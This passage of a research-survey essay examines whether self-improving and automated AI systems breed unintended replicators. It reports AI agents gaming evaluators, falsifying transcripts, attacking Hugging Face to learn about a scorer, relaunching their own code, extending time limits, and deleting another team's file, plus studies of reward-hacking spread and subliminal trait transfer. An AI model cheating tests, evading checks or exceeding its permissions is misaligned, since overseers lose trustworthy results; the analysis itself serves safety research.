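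This experiment lets agents directly influence which agents reproduce. Suppose one agent carries a selfish rule that always picks the newest agent, which is itself. Its child inherits the rule, becomes the newest agent and picks itself, so the rule stays in control until an edit removes it. A fair rule loses control as soon as it picks a parent that carries the selfish one. The selfish rule would be an unintended replicator, because it would spread however well or badly its carriers scored. It would also make the run behave like the version without an archive, which barely improved, so a takeover should show up as stalled progress.

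*Hyperagents* reports no such rule. A bonus for recent agents favours the agent that applies it, but it also favours all other recent agents and is a common way to encourage exploration.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolves its evaluators. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *who evaluates the evaluator* that each evaluator stays frozen until a checkpoint. A challenger can then replace it by doing better, by a margin that allows for statistical error, on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system erases every score the old evaluator gave. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

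On coding tasks, about nine in ten of the accepted edits changed code that the programming agent and its reviewer shared. An edit that made agents write a certain kind of code could therefore also make reviewers more lenient towards that code. The fixed examples limit this risk only for faults they can reveal. AIDE², a system that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions, takes a more cautious approach, keeping a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

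### Judging an agent by its descendants

The ability to produce good descendants can evolve separately from current performance. In another *Hyperagents* experiment, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and gave them the new task of grading mathematical solutions. The agents scored zero, but within 50 iterations they had produced descendants that scored 0.63. The gain was 0.62 when the researchers transferred only the part that writes new agents, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the part that does the task.

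The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects for this ability. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrow the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, which here means an agent together with all its descendants. They estimate an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" (CMP) by pooling every test result in its clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks passed} + \text{tasks failed in the clade of } a}.$$

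For example, one agent might pass 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children might pass 10 each. Its clade has then passed 60 of 240 tasks, or 25%. A second agent might pass 24 tasks, but its three children might pass 33 each, so its clade has passed about 51% of its tasks. The Darwin machine would favour the first agent, and the Huxley machine would favour the second.

The Huxley machine draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on the results of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest value. The distribution is wider when there are few results, so an agent from a clade with little testing can be picked even if its estimate isn't the highest.

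Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's measure predicted the best score later reached among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin machine and 0.778 for the Huxley machine when they weighted each prediction by the number of tests behind it. Without weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.406 and 0.512. From a starting score of 40%, the Huxley machine's final agent reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine's reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The difference in processor time was clearer, with the Huxley machine using 517 hours and the Darwin machine 1,231.

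Ranking agents by their children's performance is still artificial selection, as it is when cattle breeders judge a bull by his daughters' milk. It may look like a step towards selection for reproductive success, because a poor performer whose children do well can now outrank a top scorer whose children perform badly.

The measure also does not depend on how many descendants an agent has. A clade of 50 agents gets the same score as a clade of two if both pass 30% of their tasks. A replicator that filled the archive with poor coders would therefore have high fitness and a low clade score.

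The descendants' results also come from the same tests. If children inherit an evaluator exploit, each of them raises the clade's score, and ancestors that never cheated get credit too. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, but the proof assumes that earlier events never affect a test result. The deletion of answer files in GenProg violated that assumption. The Huxley machine selects for producing descendants that do well on the test, not for reproduction itself.

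The CMP estimate could still favor agents that hardly change their children. CMP is defined as the expected result of the best agent in a clade, but the estimate is closer to an average, weighted toward better agents because the system tests them more often. Suppose two agents each pass half their tasks. The first makes trivial edits, and its children also pass half. The second makes bold edits, so nine in ten of its children pass 30% of their tasks and one in ten passes 70%. With equal testing, the second agent's children average 34%, so its clade gets the lower estimate even though only that clade has made progress. Cloners had a stronger form of this advantage in autoconstructive evolution.

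### Traits that cross between lineages

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's method of selection but adds new ways to make a child. In one, an agent can also learn from agents outside its own line of descent. When two agents from different lineages have tried the same task and at least one has failed, the system shows a failing agent the record of the other's attempt and asks it to adapt anything useful to its own code. No source files pass between the agents. In another, an agent compares its own attempts at two tasks to look for a shared weakness.

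With an open-weight Qwen model, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues also prove that comparing attempts makes a successful repair more likely if the evidence from the comparison is sound. Their simulations take the size of this advantage as an input, so they show how much it would help but not whether it exists.

Sharing records in this way lets a trait spread from one lineage to another, somewhat as genes pass between bacteria. The archive attaches the new child only to the edited agent's lineage, so the family tree alone wouldn't show where a borrowed trait came from. An exploit like node 114's could then appear in two branches, and deleting one branch would leave the exploit in the other. To trace it, researchers would also need to know which records each agent had read.

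### No parasites or self-copying strategies so far

None of these papers reports a parasite or a self-copying strategy. The clearest unwanted success among them is node 114, which cheated its evaluator.

The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine explains much of this. Each parent edits only its own code and can't run another agent's editing routines, so a parasite would have no host. The version in which the first agent makes every edit is closer to Tierra, because a child there could reproduce without being able to edit code. But the archive's entry rule would reject such a child, much as Ray's parasite 0045aaa failed to reproduce when he ran it alone.

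The entry rule is less useful against passengers and code that protects itself. It tests whether an agent can edit other software but, unlike Spector's AutoDoG, does not examine the agent's offspring. An agent could pass every test while carrying a useless block of code like the hypothetical one in the first section, which includes a comment with instructions to keep it in each new version.

The runs were also small. The main SWE-bench run generated 80 agents, of which about 41 could edit code, and the Huxley machine's rule for adding agents allows only about 55 after 800 tests. Parasites in Tierra typically appeared within a few million instructions, or up to a few thousand births at roughly 800 instructions per copy. The researchers also weren't looking for code that affects copying. The *Hyperagents* team has released its logs, so someone could check whether agents with equal scores produced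 different numbers of working children, and whether the more prolific ones shared any code.

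## Automated research systems: exploited evaluators and a program that relaunched itself

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive rewrite their own code, but people choose the tasks. In an automated research system, a language model also chooses the experiment, writes a program for it and runs the program on a real computer. In 2024, one such program started launching copies of itself.

### The AI Scientist's runaway script

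The program came from the AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe how a language model first builds an archive of research ideas, reading the earlier ones before it proposes each new one. To test an idea, a coding assistant then edits a small working experiment and runs it. If the program crashes or runs out of time, the assistant gets the error message and can try again up to four times. Finally, the system writes a paper, at a cost of less than $15, and a language model reviews it.

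Very little sandboxing separated the generated code from the rest of the computer. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that relaunched the file, and Python processes multiplied until somebody stopped them. In another, the edited code saved a checkpoint at every training step and took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiment.

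The relaunching script made copies of itself that nobody had asked for, but a replicator must also pass on its variations, and this script probably could not. The processes all came from one experiment file. If a value had changed in one process's memory, any process it launched would have read the file afresh and started without the change. If the coding assistant had edited the file, every later process would have had the edit, whichever process launched it. Either way, offspring would resemble their own parents no more than they resembled the rest of the parents' generation. The processes competed for memory and processor time, but they had no inherited differences for selection to act on.

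The relaunched processes were replicators only in Dawkins's broad sense, which also covers photocopied pages. If each process had written its own altered copy of the file and launched that, the copies could have evolved. The script multiplied processes, so the underlying idea gained no extra entries in the AI Scientist's archive, which stores ideas.

In some language-modelling experiments, the generated code leaked later text into the model's input, which made its predictions look better than they were. The model that proposes new ideas has access to the archived review scores of finished ones, so an experiment with this leak and a good review could have influenced later ideas.

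Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container with limited storage and no internet access except for literature searches. They also saw benefits from the lack of guardrails. For example, they had forgotten to create an output folder for one set of experiments, and the system found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper. It could presumably have made the same repair inside a container.

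*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can write its starting code from scratch. The system explores many versions of an experiment in four stages, and the best-performing version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Experiment code therefore has parents and offspring, and the system uses a score to select which line continues. If the winning version contained a relaunch command, the next stage would inherit it. The command would normally have no effect on which version won, but if the candidates shared a machine, the extra processes might slow a version's rivals and help it win.

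The later system's automated reviewer is also lenient. Among conference papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while the corresponding figure for human reviewers in an earlier experiment was 17%. That leniency would create many opportunities for exploits if the system used the reviewer's scores to select the parents of new work. Yamada and colleagues filtered the outputs by hand at each stage for the three papers they submitted to a workshop.

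### Fast code that copied the answers

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer evolved kernels, which are small programs that perform calculations on a graphics processor. A kernel scored well if it gave the right output faster than standard code. In February 2025, Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon reran some of the kernels and found that one was about three times slower than the code it was supposed to beat. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

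*KernelBench*, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, has a weakness of this kind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench's evaluator runs the correct kernel first and the candidate second, so a candidate can copy the results that the correct kernel left behind. If the calculation takes 100 microseconds and the copying takes one, the evaluator records a speedup of 100. A kernel that copies its answers can therefore outscore every kernel that does the calculation, whereas the programs that benefited when a GenProg candidate deleted the answer files only tied with correct ones.

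Random inputs don't help, because the correct kernel's results change with the inputs. Running the candidate before the correct answer has been computed would block this particular exploit. KernelBench's inputs also vary too little in shape and memory layout, and it passed at least one kernel whose parallel threads could interfere with one another.

Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A kernel that cheated could therefore reach much of the speedup range that Sakana first announced. The follow-up introduces a sturdier benchmark, robust-kbench, which can test both the forward pass, in which a model computes its output, and the backward pass, which training uses to adjust the weights. It still reports that the system made real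 progress, translating 95% of the tasks in KernelBench's first two levels into CUDA, the language of Nvidia's graphics processors.

Language models used as evaluators have let false entries into archives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes ACES, which fills an archive with programming puzzles that require different combinations of skills. One model writes each puzzle and another labels the skills it needs. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills unrelated to the code. The labelling model repeated these skills in its labels, so most of the archive's categories filled up. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

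Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a model respond unsafely. It also found prompts that caused the classifier judging the responses to label safe ones unsafe, and these ineffective prompts filled the archive. A judge that compared responses was harder to fool than one that scored each one. The false entries in both systems exploited the evaluator but were not replicators.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical loopholes

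People have to make sure that a score reflects the mathematics they care about, even when it comes from a mathematical verifier, which seems safer than a model's opinion. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrites a program that proposes the centres of circles. The verifier rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius that the arrangement allows and returns that radius as the score.

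Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that they applied it to 67 problems, and that it rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, wrote in a November 2025 blog post accompanying the work that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the team's verifiers.

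One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers normally store distances only approximately, so the verifier accepted distances that agreed to within a tiny tolerance $\varepsilon$. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If two corners $A$ and $B$ are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, then for any other corner $P$,

$$\big|\,|PA| - |PB|\,\big| \le |AB| < \varepsilon,$$

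so the verifier treats $A$ and $B$ as equally far from $P$. Four corners in a tight cluster therefore pass for four equidistant ones. A smaller tolerance only requires a tighter cluster. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each true value must lie.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor of fixed width. A verifier that checks the shape's position only at certain moments won't detect the shape passing through a wall between those moments. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on this problem counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the best shape known. A conservative score like this may undervalue a good candidate, but uncertainty can't raise the score. The honesty check in the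 Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, counted missing evidence as a pass.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into test software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

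OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal software repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, one agent used the repository to start what became the main message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

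The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. METR concludes that their main motive was to get this information rather than to steal answers, and the fact that they could already produce the flags by then supports this. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

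Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, though those analysing agents were often unreliable. The broad account seems sound, but the more detailed counts are estimates.

Any agent that read about a technique on the message board could try it immediately, whatever its own task or score. In the ten-line loop from the first section, by contrast, a useful trick passes only to the descendants of the agent that found it. Even if the number of carriers doubled every generation, a trick that started in one agent would need eight generations to reach 256. A reset could erase an agent's recent experience, but not the messages it had posted on the board.

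Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that the others could learn from the results. In an archive that selects by score, an agent like this would probably leave no offspring, and its discovery would be lost.

But the agents were not an evolving population. OpenAI started them all from existing models, and no agent produced another, so none inherited anything from a parent agent. Nothing in METR's account suggests that an agent's success affected how many similar agents OpenAI launched later.

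The techniques on the board came closer to evolving, because agents copied them with variation. Agents took up methods for falsifying parts of their own transcripts, developed more sophisticated versions and passed those on. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, all of it small in scale. Showing selection would require tracing which versions agents adopted and whether the differences between them affected their spread.

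Training is a more worrying way for behavior to pass to later agents. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Training changes the weights that later agents start with, so if using a board raised scores, training could have made later agents more likely to use one. METR's investigation did not cover this.

### Cheating that spreads by example

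Hundreds of agents can make the same choice without influencing one another, especially if they run on the same model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested directly for such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is a common name for exploiting an evaluator. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which a correct program would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

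Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves could explain some of this gap, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead the next to cheat. A further experiment provides better evidence because it varied the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

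The 44% is much higher than the 7%, probably because the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with no cheats to look at, 30 of 68 cheated.

Cheats spread even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A rejected candidate in the ten-line loop has no offspring, but other agents can still copy its method if they can read its code.

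Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 tested cheated.

The cheating did persist within a single conversation. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record of their first problem, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the influence came almost entirely from what was in an agent's context.

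### How often current models cheat

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's experiments. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Broader tests also show large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results for several other models on the same test:

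| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating, which includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

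Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, it made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

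All such counts include only detected cases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that monitors for cheating may miss some cases.

A low rate offers less protection in a pipeline than in ordinary use, because a pipeline makes many attempts and keeps those that score well. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in $N$ attempts is

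$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With 80 attempts, as in the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, a cheating rate of 0.8% gives a 47% chance of at least one cheat, and a rate of 4.1% gives a 96% chance. A pipeline's tasks may lead to cheating more or less often than Gray Swan's do, but a single successful cheat can affect later generations if the agent that cheated scores well enough to become a parent.

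## Traits that pass between models through generated data and model judges

The agents on OpenAI's message board picked up techniques by reading about them. If a trait instead passes from each model to its successor through training, the replicator would be the trait rather than the model, and the trait can outlast every model that carries it, much as a gene outlasts individual animals.

A model can pass a trait to its successor by writing the data the successor trains on, or by judging which outputs or successors a pipeline keeps. Some pipelines use models in both roles. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a training loop in which a solver and a judge develop together on data that the loop generates.

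### A preference hidden in numbers

It's no surprise that a student trained on flattering answers learns to flatter. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported something stranger, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
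2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model's output sometimes expresses a love of cats, though its training data never mentioned animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Computer code and written reasoning also carried traits.

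In these experiments, teacher and student had to share a starting model or behave very similarly. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output changes with the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{T}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

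$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{T}J\delta\right) = \eta\,|J\delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, even if the data is only numbers. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs don't differ by $J\delta$ and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers a single small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same result over many steps. The theorem also doesn't determine how much of the trait a student will acquire.

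### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding by Simon Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer of traits through generated numbers depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different things. Ignoring those positions during training mostly removes the transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) found that telling a teacher model to love an animal affects it much like adding a steering vector, a fixed set of values, to its internal activity. A student trained on numbers the teacher writes learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector directly could not produce the preference, and students did not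 acquire it from the numbers. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why students learn so little from numbers written by a different model.

The effect is also fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at an intermediate add-on size and disappears when training can change all the weights. Transfer also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen model gave wolves as its answer 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when tested without its usual system prompt. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA. That may be too dismissive, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which the effect was most reliable.

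Ordinary text may transfer traits between models better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among other subjects, between different families of models, with some caveats. This matters more for pipelines, which seldom train models on lists of random numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a defence that can stop a trait from showing when only a minority of several datasets carry it, but doesn't stop a student model from learning the trait from any one of them.

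### Ten generations of owls

A trait can evolve only if student models pass it on to their own students. Vo and colleagues tested whether this happens by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the lists that passed a filter. That student then wrote lists to train the next, and the process repeated for ten generations.

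The teachers named an owl in every answer. Their students named one in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never named one in 300 attempts. The average loss per generation was about 14% early on and about 7% later. These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing many usable lists.

Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never named an owl, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Someone who tested only the answers, and only without that prompt, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

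Repeated training on model output also loses content, a problem known as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late one, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. Chance alone can cause the first stage. If some content appears in a fraction $f$ of a model's outputs, a training set of $n$ outputs will miss it with probability

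$$(1-f)^n.$$

Content that appears on average once in 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 10,000 outputs. If it is absent and the next model trains only on that set, the model has no example to relearn it from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that sampling settings that favour likely words make this loss worse.

Model collapse makes it harder for models to faithfully inherit rare traits, such as a habit that appears only after an unusual request. A preference that slightly biases thousands of number lists is less vulnerable. Collapse can also make a common trait universal by removing the alternatives, which would be drift rather than selection.

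Model collapse is avoidable. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that loss of variety is inevitable when model output replaces all the earlier data, but other studies have prevented collapse by continuing to include real data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a method that generates more varied data improved every benchmark score over nine generations, but good benchmark scores don't show that rare content survived.

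### Do model judges favour their own answers?

The second route matters most if judges favour models like themselves. To find out, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

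$$D = (\text{average rank from the other seven judges}) - (\text{rank from its own author}).$$

Because $D$ compares rankings of the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's bias score. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals but had a bias of only 0.97, because the other judges also put its answers near the top. Its bias was almost as large as it could be, since an answer that others rank second can rise only one place.

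Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias about the same, at 1.26 places. Naming the authors reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, so the judges were probably responding to style or content rather than names. Doctors had not finished their own blind review, and each model may apply the same standard when writing and judging answers. Either way, a pipeline that used such a judge would keep more output like the judge's own.

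A judge may also favour its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often voted for that answer too. Uncertainty about which answers were bad accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments that the team repeated. Once this was accounted for, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

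Uncertainty could also explain some of the medical results. A judge that ranks partly at random puts everything closer to the middle, which would raise the two Qwen models' answers, since they usually ranked near the bottom. Uncertainty can't explain the bias of 2.22 places for GPT-5.6 Terra, because the panel already ranked that model's answers above the middle.

The results of other controlled tests disagree. Żatuchin (2026) reviews many of these tests in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In one, reported by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers over others of equal quality and nine did the opposite. Żatuchin also reanalysed 21,828 choices between human and model descriptions by five older models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, compared with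 36% for people. The extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 percentage points and may have been zero. (Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on his business.) A shared preference like this favours model-written text over human text but gives no model lineage an advantage over another.

Keeping models from judging their own work does not eliminate bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges that never scored their own answers still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. He also reports that rewriting both answers in one style, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Hiding authorship also helps, by preventing bias from labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the label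 "self" raised scores and "other" lowered them, whether or not the labels were true. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families.

### Traits that travel through a judge's scores

A judge can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats. The preferred list was the one whose probability this instruction raised most. Training on these preferences raised the student's preference for cats by about 5 points compared with a control, and training on the reversed preferences lowered it by about 8. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect.

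In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the student makes eight attempts at a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 clearly shifted the student towards the judge's animal. To a first approximation, the shift depends on the covariance between the judge's scores and how far training on each attempt would move the student towards the trait. This resembles Okasha's condition for selection and the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change.

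The shifts were small, typically changing the odds between two animal names by several per cent, and few were visible in the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student. However, when they gave judges a preference for rude or harsh answers, that trait did appear in some students' answers. In both studies the score was the probability the judge assigned to a text, so neither shows that an ordinary written verdict would also carry a trait.

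### When a trait would be an unintended replicator

An inherited trait may have no effect on its own spread. To be an unintended replicator, it must also vary and give the models that carry it more student models, or a better chance of being kept, than equally capable models without it.

Traits can change as they pass from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour often made their students more likely to choose a related colour. Selection could act on this variation only if the students then passed on their new colour rather than the teacher's.

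Vo and colleagues also compared eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. The teachers named owls equally often, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The filter removes lists that mention owls, so it favours teachers that have the trait but don't show it in their lists. If students inherited this tendency, a filter meant to remove a trait would select for hiding it, much as Ofria's test in Avida did.

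A judge can give carriers a more direct advantage. Żatuchin cites a finding by Li and colleagues that judges favour models related to them, for example by inheritance. If the judge never changes, the trait benefits only from that judge's scores, and replacing the judge ends the advantage. But if the winners become the next judges, carriers select other carriers, so the trait helps to copy itself. Biologists call a gene that works this way a green-beard gene.

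Such a trait would have trouble getting started. Suppose a share $p$ of models carry it, each judge is a random member of the population, and judges that carry it keep a carrier $1+b$ times as readily as a non-carrier. Other judges are neutral, and a fraction $\rho$ of a carrier's students inherit the trait. The expected share in the next generation is then

$$p' = \rho\,p\left(1+\frac{b\,p(1-p)}{1+bp}\right).$$

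With $b = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.93$, the trait tends to die out if it starts below about 21%, and otherwise settles near 71%. (The value of $\rho$ comes from the later rate of decline in the owl experiment, which measured the trait's strength rather than the share of students with it, so it's only a rough guide.) A new trait in one model would therefore usually disappear, while one that is already common could become entrenched. If one permanent judge had the same bias, however, even a rare trait would spread. *The Alignment Game* (2025), a theoretical study of repeated selection and retraining, also finds that the order of selection matters and can give power to whoever selects first.

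Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the full loop in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' answers. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. One series did strengthen a trait, but the trait faded when the series started with 26 examples instead of 24. A variant that trained on free-form documents strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 trials.

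Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round of training continued from the previous model's weights, but restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped this. However, a fixed rule always marked the predecessor's answer as better, so the trait was favored regardless of its effect on the answers.

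These experiments show inheritance, variation and biased judging separately, and sometimes two of them together. None of them has models with a trait compete against equally capable models without it to become the next teachers and judges. A direct test would run this competition for several generations, then repeat it with judges from an unrelated model family. If the trait spread only under related judges, and faster than random drift could explain, it would be an unintended replicator.

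## Language models built to replicate: what selection did to them

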